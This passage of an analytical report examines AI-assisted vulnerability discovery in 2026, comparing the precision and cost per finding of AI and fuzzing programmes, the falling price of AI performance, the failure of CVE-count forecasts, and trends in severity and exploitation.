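| Claude Opus 4.6 | Firefox | – | 112 | 112 | 100% |
| Mythos Preview, to May 2026 | Mostly long-audited code | – | 1,752 assessed | about 1,587 | 90.6% |
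| Big Sleep, to October 2026 | Outside projects | – | 87 | at least 82 | at least 94% |
| Patch the Planet, to November 2026 | Open-source projects | – | 2,118 | at least 506 | at least 24% |
| OpenAI's kernel run, November 2026 | Linux kernel | $1.2 million | 948 | 948, by exploit | – |

Five of the six programmes have too little data in the effort column to plot a yield curve, and the kernel run provides only one point. Anthropic offered Glasswing partners up to $100 million in credits, but dividing that by the number of findings would not give the cost per finding, because partners may not have spent the full amount.

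Less powerful models can also achieve high precision. Lbath and colleagues list a research agent, RepoAudit, with 94% of its reported bugs confirmed or fixed by maintainers in May 2025, and a system for Android apps that reached 97% that August. In October 2026, a published set-up using DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download, reached 94.5% on one production codebase. But an agent could reach 100% by discarding every doubtful candidate, and so miss many real flaws.

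### Agents that write and run fuzzers

Before a fuzzer can test a library, someone has to read the library's documentation, work out how to call its functions and write a harness. After a crash, someone has to decide whether it is a new bug. CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) describes a system called fuzzlab that uses a language model for much of this work. Fuzzlab runs standard fuzzers, including LibFuzzer and AFL++.

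Fuzzlab first uses conventional machine learning to rank a project's functions by how likely they are to contain a bug. The ranking is based on several dozen signals, such as how often developers have changed a function and how densely it uses dangerous memory operations. The language model then writes harnesses for the highest-ranked functions. Fuzzlab compiles each harness and runs it with a fuzzer. If the build fails, or the fuzzer soon stops reaching new code, the model receives the error messages or coverage data and rewrites the harness.

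A fuzzlab campaign normally runs for ten cycles. After each cycle, fuzzlab shifts time to the more productive harnesses, much as ClusterFuzz does. It also estimates how much reachable code is left, using a statistical method from the same line of research as Böhme's, and ends the campaign if more fuzzing no longer seems worthwhile. When a program crashes, the model classifies whether the fault lies in the library or in how the harness called it.

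In three weeks in April and May 2026, fuzzlab tested 50 open-source projects and recorded over 100,000 crashes. Of these, 696 were unique, spread across 38 projects. CERT Polska counts 550 of the unique crashes as real and 141 as false positives, and does not account for the other five. Over 2,057 cycles, the system found about one real, unique crash every four cycles.

About a fifth of the unique crashes were false positives, a far higher share than among ordinary fuzzer reports. If a model wrote the harness, a crash may come from a mistake in the harness rather than in the library. The count of 550 also depends on how the model sorted the crashes, and a maintainer might sort some of them differently.

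Fuzzlab averaged 11 real crashes per project, not far from the roughly 17 bugs that the average OSS-Fuzz project probably had when it joined. However, unique crashes are not the same as bugs, and some of the 50 projects may have been fuzzed before. A forecaster would do better to treat the result as an early burst than to expect another 550 crashes every three weeks.

Two of the disclosed bugs were serious. One could let software inside a VirtualBox virtual machine escape to the host computer. The other let anyone halt a web server protected by the ModSecurity firewall by sending a single request containing an empty value. The programmers had apparently copied the ModSecurity mistake into three files, but it has only one CVE record.

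It is hard to say whether a fuzzer or an AI system found these flaws. The fuzzer produced the crashes, but it needed harnesses to do so, and a model wrote many of them from a ranking that a third kind of software had produced. Whether a find counts as a fuzzing discovery or an AI discovery depends on which one the person filing the CVE record credits. CERT Polska does not consider fuzzlab a general-purpose agent, because ordinary code decides what to do next.

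OpenAI's kernel search gives agents more of the work. OpenAI describes a pipeline in which scout and analyst agents look for vulnerabilities, and later stages validate each one, assess whether an attacker could exploit it and generate a patch. The pipeline drops candidates that fail its checks before anyone outside sees them, so only those that pass count as reports. We can infer little about how often the scouts were right from the 948 that passed.

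A system can also find many flaws with a very weak model, if the software around it is good. De Wachter and colleagues scanned more than 4,000 C and C++ projects on three desktop machines. Conventional programs searched each project's history for incomplete fixes, such as a patch that added a length check to one function but left a similar function unchanged. A small model then ranked the candidates, and stronger agents and human reviewers checked the highest-ranked ones.

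On its own, the small model ranked a vulnerable function above its repaired version only 56% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. In a test on 75 known vulnerabilities, its ranking put the right function among the first 25 candidates about 1.4 times as often as a random order did. Even so, the whole system led to 187 confirmed memory-safety findings, or about one for every 21 projects. These findings seem to be due mostly to the choice of where to look and the checking afterwards.

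### What did each finding cost?

The cost of a finding has two parts, searching and checking. Let S be the total cost of the search, C the number of confirmed findings, h the cost of checking one report and p the precision. Then

cost per confirmed finding = S/C + h/p

because confirming one finding means checking 1/p reports on average. Suppose an engineer who costs $125 an hour needs four hours per report, so that h is $500. At Heelan's ratio of one true finding to 50 false ones, checking costs about $25,000 per confirmed finding. At XBOW's 72% it costs about $700, and at Mythos Preview's 90.6% about $550.

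Better precision has therefore already removed most of the cost of false alarms. Raising precision from 90.6% to 100% would save only about $50 more. Much larger savings would require less checking time per report, for example because every report comes with a working exploit.

Two of the searches have a published total cost. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on OpenBSD and got several dozen findings, or roughly $330 to $560 per finding if "several dozen" means 36 to 60. De Wachter and colleagues report that OpenAI's kernel run used $1,213,430 in API credits, at the price a customer would pay. That is $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws.

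Some of those flaws may not have been new. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that people were publicly discussing a third of them. If others had found that entire third first, the run produced about 632 new vulnerabilities at a cost of $1,920 each.

The table compares these costs with the earlier estimate for syzbot.

| Search | Cost per finding | Failed attempts included? | Human checking included? | Duplicates removed? |
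|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD | about $330 to $560 | Yes, all thousand runs | No | Unclear |
| OpenAI on the Linux kernel | $1,280 | Yes, within this run | No | Only within the run |
| The same, without publicly discussed flaws | about $1,920 | Yes, within this run | No | Yes, if discussion means an earlier find |
| syzbot on the Linux kernel, 2023 | about $110 | Yes | No | Yes |

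The cost figure for the kernel search is higher than the one for OpenBSD, but it covers only flaws that give an attacker full control and includes a patch for each. The OpenBSD findings varied in severity, and the most serious could only crash the machine. Four hours of human checking per report would add $500 to either figure, roughly doubling the OpenBSD cost and raising the kernel cost by about 40%.

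The kernel is also the only target where a comparison with fuzzing makes sense. OpenAI's cost per finding is nearly 12 times syzbot's, but syzbot's average of $110 per report covers bugs of every kind, many of them useless to an attacker. If fewer than about one in 12 syzbot reports is an exploitable privilege escalation, the agents found that kind of flaw at lower cost.

The share of syzbot's bugs that are exploitable is unknown. In the Debian experiments with Mayhem, experts judged about 10% of the bugs in a small sample exploitable, and in the larger search Mayhem exploited 1.8% of the bugs it found. At those rates, an exploitable syzbot bug would cost about $1,100 or $6,100 to find. This is only a rough guide because the kernel is very different from Debian's small programs, but it suggests that agents were at least competitive on cost. The syzbot estimates also exclude the work of identifying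 the exploitable crashes and writing the exploits, both of which the OpenAI price covers.

The comparison between the two searches also depends on when they were done. By 2023, syzbot had been fuzzing the kernel for about six years and had long since found the bugs that were easy for it. OpenAI's run was probably one of the first thorough searches of the kernel by a model this strong, so many of the flaws it found may have been easy ones for this kind of tool. OpenAI also reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. The next 948 could therefore cost more to find with the same model, or less with a better one.

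### How selective reporting makes AI look cheaper

Quoting only the $50 run would understate the cost of the OpenBSD search by a factor of 400. Leaving out whole searches that found few or no flaws has a similar effect. Suppose ten companies each spend $20,000 searching a different program. Two find 20 flaws each, three find five each and five find nothing. In total, they spend $200,000 to find 55 flaws, or about $3,600 per flaw. If only the two most successful companies publish, the published total is $40,000 for 40 flaws, or $1,000 per flaw. Even if both reports are accurate, the published average is too low by a factor of more than three.

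Companies that sell models have a reason to publish their best results, and researchers do it too, because failures make less interesting talks. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* recounts a 2026 conference talk by Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini, who used the company's coding agent to find several remotely exploitable flaws in the kernel. He had never found such a flaw before. This is good evidence that agents can help an expert do something new, but we can't work out the average cost of a search from successes alone.

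Precision figures have the same problem, because they mostly come from well-run programmes. Lbath and colleagues found that the share of reports that projects confirmed ranged from about 5% at curl in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library. Many of the invalid reports to curl came from people who passed on a chatbot's answer without checking it. A forecast based on vendors' precision figures would greatly underestimate how many invalid reports maintainers receive.

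Some fuzzing reports are selective too, such as the list of bugs found with AFL. But syzbot and OSS-Fuzz run continuously on fixed sets of targets, and their totals include the months when they found little. Comparing a vendor's best search with syzbot's average year therefore favours the vendor. It would be fairer to compare two continuous programmes, or the best week of each. DIE's 48 bugs in JavaScript engines in one week, at $70 to $150 each, would be a reasonable fuzzing result to compare with a vendor's selected results.

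The counts can also be too low, because many findings stay private. But adding up the totals of several programmes can count the same flaw more than once. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks. The Linux kernel's developers now ask people to treat any bug they found with a language model as public, presumably because others with similar models are likely to find it too.

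Lbath and colleagues recommend that finders publish how many targets and reports each result comes from. De Wachter and colleagues come close by giving both the number of projects they searched and the number of findings. A forecaster can use that ratio to estimate how many findings the next thousand projects would yield, whereas a list of 187 flaws would be of little help without the number of projects searched.

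### How fast is the same performance getting cheaper?

The costs above will date quickly, because running a model of a given ability gets cheaper every few months. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated how fast by tracking the cost of the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks over three years (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The benchmarks covered mathematics, science and games such as chess. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, gives the average fall as 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

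Prices for individual tasks can fall much faster than the average. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats an example from Epoch AI. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of advanced science at a cost of about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached roughly the same score for $0.0004 per question, a fall of about 725-fold. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months, so the fall in this example was about 15 times larger. A forecaster who took it as typical would make the same mistake as one who priced OpenBSD flaws at $50.

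The price of a given level of AI performance does not fall at a constant rate. Lbath and colleagues cite Epoch AI's report for a decline of 4.7-fold a year for a level that AI first reached two years earlier. A likely reason is that only the newest and most expensive model can reach a level at first, so the price drops sharply when a smaller model catches up. After two years, small models can already reach it, and further savings are harder to achieve. The right rate for a forecast therefore depends on how long AI has had the ability. AI has been able to find shallow bugs for some time, but writing hundreds of kernel exploits in one run is new, so its price may fall more than 4.7-fold in the first year.

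Other ways of measuring the price give much slower declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected more than 21,000 posted prices for over 3,200 models. The price of the same model fell by about 10% a year. Adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, prices fell by about half each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models that reason at length use more text for each task, which outweighed the lower price of the text.

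These results are compatible because they measure different things. Epoch AI's figure suits a buyer who wants last year's performance and will switch to whichever model supplies it most cheaply. Zhu's figure per task is closer to what a buyer pays when moving to newer models that do more reasoning. A company searching for vulnerabilities could be either kind of buyer. It might repeat last year's search with a cheap model, or spend the same money on the best model available to look for flaws that last year's search missed.

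For a search that costs $1,280 per finding today, the choice of rate makes an enormous difference:

| Yearly fall in price | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None (Zhu, per completed task) | $1,280 | $1,280 |
| 2.1-fold (Zhu, adjusted for quality) | about $620 | about $300 |
| 4.7-fold (Epoch AI, two years after a level is first reached) | about $270 | about $60 |
| 13-fold (Roodman, average) | about $100 | about $8 |

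None of these rates comes from vulnerability searches, in which an agent has to build software, run it and deal with whatever goes wrong. Exam questions and chess positions have known answers and need little checking. Benchmark scores can also improve because the questions have leaked into the training data. When Zhu left out benchmarks with signs of such leaks, the quality-adjusted rate changed by a factor of about 1.6 a year, which is most of the decline it measured.

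Lbath and colleagues cite one example from security, a June 2026 post by the company RunSybil about reproducing top results from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge with generally available models and $600. Ten months earlier, each finalist had a budget of up to $135,000. The teams may not have spent it all, and RunSybil had the advantage of knowing what had worked, so the price fell by less than the difference between these two figures, though probably still by a lot.

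Even a correct rate would only give the price of repeating the same search. Maintainers will have fixed at least some of the flaws it found, so the next search has to find others, which are likely to be harder to find. Suppose that agents searching unchanged code follow the same kind of curve as fuzzers, with each doubling of the total search adding the same number of flaws. If a company spends $1 million a year and prices stay the same, the second million would double the total search, but the third would add only 0.6 of a doubling and the fourth 0.4. The company would find fewer flaws each year, at a higher cost per flaw.

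If prices instead fall 4.7-fold a year, the second million buys 4.7 times as much searching as the first and adds 2.5 doublings. Every later million adds between 2.2 and 2.3. The company then finds about the same number of flaws each year, at about the same cost per finding, because cheaper models only make up for the growing difficulty. If prices fell 13-fold a year, each later million would add 3.7 doublings, so the company would find only two thirds more flaws even with prices falling almost three times as fast.

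Lbath and colleagues' projection that the cost of a validated finding will fall by a factor of 4.7 each year is therefore quite optimistic for code that agents have already searched. It could still hold if agents keep moving to programs that nobody has searched, or if each new model makes a different set of flaws easy to find.

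## What did forecasts from past counts predict for 2026?

Forecasts from past counts predicted roughly 60,000 CVE records for 2026. The year's count passed that number in September and will probably end above 120,000. The two older forecasting methods either extend the series of past counts or fit a curve that levels off as vulnerabilities run out. Both assume that people will keep finding and recording vulnerabilities much as before, an assumption that did not hold in 2026.

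### Extending the series

The simplest forecast takes last year's total and adds the usual growth. The monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to these yearly totals:

| Year | CVE records published | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 14,287 | – |
| 2021 | 19,862 | 39% |
| 2022 | 24,647 | 24% |
| 2023 | 28,312 | 15% |
| 2024 | 39,718 | 40% |
| 2025 | 47,801 | 20% |

The number of records grew by an average of 27% a year. At that rate, there would have been about 60,900 records in 2026. If growth had matched that of 2024, the year with the highest growth, there would have been 67,100.

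Even this series partly reflects changes in who issues records, not just how many vulnerabilities are discovered. The Linux kernel's developers became an issuer in February 2024 and, as Epoch AI notes, began publishing records for thousands of fixes that they had carried over to older versions. Part of that year's 40% growth therefore came from these records.

Statistical models refine the same idea. Exponential smoothing, for example, keeps a running estimate of the current level and updates it with each new count:

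new level = α × latest count + (1 − α) × old level

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. If the old level is 5,000 records a month, the latest count is 6,000 and α is 0.3, the new level is 5,300. The forecast starts from the new level and includes a trend or seasonal pattern if the model has one. A small α reduces the effect of random jumps but makes the forecast slower to reflect real changes. No value of α makes it possible to predict a change that the data show no sign of.

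In February 2026, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) published its annual forecast, with a median of 59,427 records for the year and a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). FIRST used a new statistical model that accounts for a change in publication patterns in 2017 and 2018. Its median was close to the 60,900 that simple arithmetic gives.

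FIRST had changed its method because its previous forecast was barely high enough. Its range for 2025 ended at 50,000, and Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) reports a final count of 49,972. Bitsight's forecast for 2025 was slightly too high. Its *4 Predictions Our Researchers Say Could Break (or Break Through) in 2026* gives the forecast as 48,675 to 58,956 and the actual number as 48,185. The forecast would have been right by FIRST's count, so forecasters need to specify in advance which count will be used to judge them.

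The new interval is very wide, running from about half the median to about double it. This makes it symmetrical in ratios, as a lognormal distribution is. If we assume that distribution, the forecast implied about a 30% chance that 2026 would bring fewer records than 2025, which is high for a count that had risen every year since 2020. It also implied about a 10% chance of a total above 100,000. Éireann Leverett of FIRST told Computer Weekly that there was a 10% chance of exceeding 118,000, roughly the interval's upper end, but an interval of this shape would normally leave only a 5% chance above that point.

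### Curves that level off

The other method starts from the idea that a product contains a limited number of vulnerabilities. In 2005 the computer scientists Omar Alhazmi and Yashwant Malaiya proposed a logistic model for the number found in one product, such as a version of Windows. If y is the number found by time t, then

dy/dt = A × y × (B − y)

where B is the total that people will eventually find and A is a constant that sets the speed. The factor B − y is the number still left. The factor y stands for growing attention, because a product that becomes popular attracts more people who search it and learn how it works. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

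y(t) = B / (B × C × e^(−A×B×t) + 1)

The constant C depends on how many vulnerabilities people knew about at the start. In the logistic model, people find vulnerabilities slowly while the product is new, fastest when they have found half of the total, and slowly again towards the end. A fuzzer's expected yield, by contrast, falls from the first input. The patterns differ because the logistic model describes discoveries over calendar time, during which the effort people put into searching rises and falls.

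B is hard to estimate from early data. Suppose two products each have 100 known vulnerabilities, and that number would double every year if the supply were unlimited. One product has 10,000 vulnerabilities in total and the other has 100,000. After three years, the model predicts about 750 known vulnerabilities in the first and 790 in the second, a gap that ordinary noise could hide. After ten years, it predicts about 9,100 and 50,600. A forecaster can estimate B well only once finds have begun to slow, and by then the estimate is less useful.

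The model also assumes that B and A stay fixed. Developers who add code raise B, and a better tool can raise both, because it finds flaws faster and finds some that nobody could reach before. These assumptions fit the CVE catalogue even less well than they fit a single product, because the catalogue covers thousands of products and keeps adding new ones.

Fitting one logistic curve to the whole catalogue would not have helped predict 2026. In that model, the percentage growth in the rate of new finds is A × (B − 2y), which can only fall as y rises. But the yearly count grew by 20% in 2025 and more than doubled in 2026. No choice of A, B and C produces that pattern, so a saturation model would have been at least as far off as simple extrapolation.

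### Why there are two February forecasts

Gamblin (2026) wrote in May, in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, that FIRST had predicted roughly 43,757 records for the year. That number is the sum of twelve monthly forecasts, from 3,338 for January to 3,876 for December. The 59,427 figure is a separate forecast for the whole year.

The monthly forecasts imply a fall of about 8% from Epoch AI's total for 2025, while the yearly median implies a rise of 24%. Monthly medians need not add up to the yearly median, but a gap this large suggests that the figures came from different models. Gamblin describes the February model as trained on behaviour in 2024 and 2025, whereas FIRST describes its yearly model as using data back to 2017.

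Whether the forecast was already failing in spring depends on the baseline. From January to April, issuers published 20,293 records, 46.3% more than the 13,873 in the monthly forecasts. The yearly forecast had a median of 59,427 records. If a third of those came in the first four months, as in 2025, the expected count would be about 19,800, and the actual count was 2% higher.

Gamblin then fitted an exponential smoothing model to daily counts from January 2020 to April 2026 and projected 65,632 records for the year. FIRST published this projection in June as a revised forecast of about 66,000. The revised forecast is 50% above the sum of the monthly forecasts but only 10% above the yearly median.

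News reports mixed the two. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, gives the 46.3% overshoot and then the median of 59,427 as the earlier forecast. A reader who added 46.3% to that median would expect about 87,000 records, which nobody had forecast.

### How wrong were the forecasts?

Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. In 2026, the monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year as of 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning.

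Two more months at October's pace would bring the year's total to 89,749 + 2 × 16,949, or about 123,600, which is 5% above the top of FIRST's interval (117,673). Epoch AI, which counts slightly differently, had 17,223 records for November and 109,348 for the year by 5 December, so the total was still inside the interval then. At November's average of 574 a day, it will pass the top of the interval around 20 December.

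The table compares the forecasts with a final total of 123,600. The first, third and fifth rows are simple extrapolations from Epoch AI's yearly totals.

| Forecast for 2026 | Records | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 plus the same increase again | 55,900 | 55% |
| FIRST's yearly median, February | 59,427 | 52% |
| Average growth since 2020 | 60,900 | 51% |
| FIRST's revision, June | about 66,000 | 47% |
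| Growth of the best year, 2024 | 67,100 | 46% |
| Experts' projection, September | 96,000 | 22% |

The June revision was the most disappointing of these, because it had four months of 2026 data and hardly improved on the February median. Its model projected between 5,300 and 6,200 records for each remaining month. The actual count was 28% above the projection in May, more than double it in August and almost three times it in October.

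The September projection comes from Greig (2026), in *Google*, who also reports that CISA had counted more than 67,000 records by then. To end the year at only 96,000, issuers would have had to publish about 290 records a day from then on, roughly the average since January. In September they published about 500 a day. A forecaster who averaged over the whole year could therefore miss badly, even after seeing most of the surge.

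FIRST's 90% interval, 30,000 to 118,000, did much better than its median. If the total ends near 123,600, the forecast will have put the chance of a total at least that high at about 4%. A sound 90% interval should miss about one year in ten, so one narrow miss is weak evidence against it. The 2025 result was at the very top of its range, though, which makes it more likely that the method forecasts too low. The interval is also so wide that it gives a security team little help in deciding how many people to hire.

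### How much of the rise is due to AI?

The records establish only a low minimum for AI's contribution. Lbath and colleagues found 268 records naming an AI system as finder in 2025 and 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. The increase of about 2,000 is 4% of the roughly 50,000 additional records. Records crediting AI made up 2.4 to 2.8% of the total in each quarter, but this is a lower bound because only 43% of the year's records name any finder.

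Many bugs found by AI never get their own record. Mozilla fixed 271 bugs found with Anthropic's models in a single version of Firefox, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), but Gamblin counted only 176 records from Mozilla between January and April. Anthropic said in May that Mythos Preview had identified more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity bugs, but by 9 November VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with 442 records, about 0.5% of the year's total.

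Cornelißen reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing". He may well be right, but the share of records crediting AI stayed flat. If AI had grown from a small part of discovery in the first quarter to most of it by autumn, and finders had kept crediting it at the same rate, that share should have multiplied. So if Bressers is right, either AI already accounted for much of discovery in early 2026, or finders credited it less often as its use spread.

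The second explanation fits the data on who published the records. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of records software makers and projects issued for their own products rose 2.8-fold, while the number from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty companies, rose 1.6-fold. These rates and the overall total imply that software makers and projects supplied about four fifths of the rise. A company that scans its own code with an AI system has little reason to credit anyone. Before 2026, third-party records had been growing faster, and Lbath and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that code owners have gained the most from AI so far.

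The division between the groups is rough, however, because it follows the CVE Program's labels. An issuer labelled as a hosted service counts as a software maker even if it publishes records for other people's projects.

Some of the new records describe vulnerabilities that were already public. Gamblin attributed the early overshoot almost entirely to two issuers. GitHub was backfilling, which means assigning CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities it had previously listed only in its own database. VulnCheck was assigning them to vulnerabilities that no other issuer had claimed. GitHub's count for January through April rose from 785 in 2025 to 4,313 in 2026, and VulnCheck's rose from 26 to 837.

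These increases total 4,339, almost exactly the catalogue's net growth over those months. They explain only about two thirds of the overshoot of 6,420, because Gamblin measured the overshoot against a forecast of a decline. Cataloguing is still a good explanation for the first four months, but a much weaker one for the whole year, because about nine tenths of the increase came after April.

GitHub and VulnCheck remained important, as two of the six issuers that together supplied two thirds of the rise up to October, according to Lbath and colleagues. The other four are Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft, which all publish records for their own software. The increase also reached every class of vulnerability and about two thirds of the largest issuers, which a change in one issuer's habits could not explain.

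Growth of 20%, as in 2025, would have added about 7,900 records in the first ten months. If GitHub and VulnCheck had kept up the extra cataloguing they did from January to April, that would have added another 10,800. This rough calculation leaves about 31,000 of the 50,000 additional records, or roughly 60%, that could be due to AI.

AI is the most likely source of most of the remainder, but the 60% is a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. Backfilling may have sped up after April, which would lower the figure. The figure would be higher if GitHub's extra records included many flaws found by AI, or if people used AI to find flaws they would otherwise have found by hand. Some of the remainder may also come from more software and more people looking for flaws.

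New issuers probably explain little of it. The May issue of the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) lists 23 new issuers and a total of more than 500. When a software maker starts publishing its own records, some of them replace records that someone else would have written. MITRE, which long assigned identifiers for products without an issuer of their own, published 29% fewer records from January to April than in the same months a year earlier, and Gamblin attributes this to such transfers.

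Two other changes suggest that people were discovering more vulnerabilities, not just cataloguing more. In the first ten months of 2026, records credited 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or groups not credited in any earlier record. That share had fallen every year since 2022, to 51% in 2025. Better tools would let newcomers find vulnerabilities, though some of these newcomers may be people whose older work GitHub had only just catalogued.

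The age of the bugs is harder to explain by backfilling. From July to October, issuers reported 6 to 11 times as many severe bugs at least ten years old per month as in 2025. Lbath and colleagues measured a bug's age from the release that introduced it to its fix, so a bug fixed long ago does not look older because it was recorded late. However, most of the increase followed the overall rise, and outside the Linux kernel only 2 to 3% of records have a known age.

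Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded more firmly, in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and the types of vulnerability that people find. Greig reports that Google's count of disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and that most of the flaws AI agents found were medium- or high-risk. Google also noted that many disclosures came from a handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink. These findings don't show what share of the increase AI caused.

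### Are the new vulnerabilities more severe?

Issuers usually score a vulnerability from 0 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counts as High or Critical. Lbath and colleagues found that the share of scored records rated High or Critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in the period from July to October 2026. The rise remained when they compared only the same issuers and the same types of vulnerability, so a change in the mix of issuers does not explain it.

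The change also began before the surge. With the issuers of 2025 held fixed, the share was rising by four percentage points a year, from 38% in 2023. The records that name an AI finder were about as severe as other records from the same issuers, so it is hard to attribute the change to AI.

The share has since fallen, from a peak of 61% in August to 51% in November, according to Epoch AI's monthly figures. A forecast that extended the summer's trend would have been wrong by November.

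An earlier forecast of severity failed too. Trend Micro's *making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports that the share of vulnerabilities rated Critical (a score of 9 or more) fell from about 13% in 2024 to 7% in 2025, and predicts that it would keep falling. Epoch AI's figures, which use the issuer's own score when there is one, show a smaller fall in 2025 and then a rise from 8% to 11% in 2026.

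### Did attacks rise as well?

More published vulnerabilities need not mean more attacks. In May, Gamblin called a record "actionable" if CISA had listed the flaw as exploited or if a standard prediction system gave it more than a 10% chance of exploitation. Of the 7,773 records that Gamblin expected from GitHub between May and December, only 47 would be actionable. The June revision made the same argument about the whole catalogue. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarises that argument as a rise in published vulnerabilities while the number of dangerous ones stays largely flat.

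Later counts of exploited vulnerabilities do not support "flat". KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) reports 324 additions to CISA's catalogue by 27 November, 45% more than its figure of 224 for 2025. That figure probably covers only the same part of the year, since Trend Micro reports 245 for all of 2025. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that Google's count rose by almost 100%, presumably over equal periods.

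VulnCheck finds that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. The constant share is only partly reassuring, because an increase from 48,150 records to 100,000 would still roughly double the number of exploited vulnerabilities, from about 670 to 1,400.

Attackers exploited between 45% and 100% more vulnerabilities in 2026, depending on the count. CISA's catalogue, the most widely used count, grew much more slowly than the number of records. A forecaster who assumed that attacks would rise in proportion to records would have overestimated the catalogue's growth by a factor of almost three.

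The timing of attacks has shifted much less. The median time before CISA lists a flaw has stayed at two to five days, and Lbath and colleagues found no trend in the share of each year's entries that appeared on or before the day of the CVE record, which was 24 to 30%. Public exploit code came later in 2026, a median of five days after the record, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

The security company Mandiant measures a different interval, the time from a patch to the first known attack. This interval has fallen sharply, but most of the drop came too early for AI to be the cause. The average was 63 days in 2018 and 2019 and 5 days by 2023, when language models were not yet finding flaws in real programs. For 2025, Mandiant estimated that attacks began on average 7 days before the patch. A few attacks that stay hidden for months can lower such an average a lot without changing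 the median.

Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI mainly to study patches and announcements and turn known flaws into attacks, rather than to find new ones. One example is a flaw that an AI agent from the company Hacktron found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. CISA added it to its catalogue in February. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of its disclosure and five more within a week, which is about as fast as CISA's typical listing has been since 2022.

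The timing data cannot yet rule out a recent change. Lbath and colleagues included only records with at least 104 days of follow-up, so their figures for 2026 stop in mid-July. By mid-July, issuers had published about 39,000 of the 109,000 records that the catalogue gained by early December. The last of October's records will not have 104 days of follow-up until mid-February 2027.

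## Are the recent jumps breaks from earlier trends?

Issuers will probably publish about twice as many vulnerability records in 2026 as forecasters expected. Because forecasts of a noisy series often fail, we can better judge how unusual the year was by how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same increase. That would be roughly three to four years for CVE records and about seven months for AI models' ability to write exploits. Models can also complete longer hacking tasks than the earlier trend predicted, but the tests contain too few long tasks to show how much longer. It is much less clear that models became far better at finding vulnerabilities, because companies also began spending far more on the search.

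### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technological progress, uses the word discontinuity for abrupt progress far above the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines its size in years:

discontinuity = (progress since the last data point ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last data point

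Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, someone reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a field that stalls for a century and then catches up with its old trend in one step has no discontinuity.

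If earlier growth was exponential at a rate of g per year, the number of years of progress is ln(new ÷ old) ÷ ln(1 + g). AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large. It calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to lie well outside it.

Whether a jump breaks from an earlier trend depends heavily on the metric. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) finds that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive, but not clearly ahead in energy per dollar. The choice of curve can matter just as much. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, in which percentage growth keeps rising.

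Whether a jump looks like a break also depends on the period used to fit the trend. Epoch AI finds that its general index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. An 8-point advance therefore equals about 7 months of progress at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one.

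AI Impacts found a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate in 20 of the 38 trends it examined, but it had picked trends that looked likely to contain one. Even AlexNet, the program that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and made neural networks popular, did not make a jump that large when compared with the contest's two previous years.

### How large was the jump in CVE records?

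Issuers published 2.26 times as many records from January to October 2026 as in the same months of 2025. The catalogue had grown by 20% in 2025, so

ln(2.26) ÷ ln(1.20) ≈ 4.5

years of growth arrived in one. Subtracting the year that passed leaves a discontinuity of 3.5 years.

The result for the full year depends on the choices that AI Impacts describes. The next table assumes a final count of 123,600 for 2026 and uses Epoch AI's totals for earlier years. Like AI Impacts, it averages progress between the first and last years of each period.

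| Period that sets the earlier trend | Discontinuity if growth was exponential | Discontinuity if growth was linear |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2025 | 2.9 years | 10.3 years |
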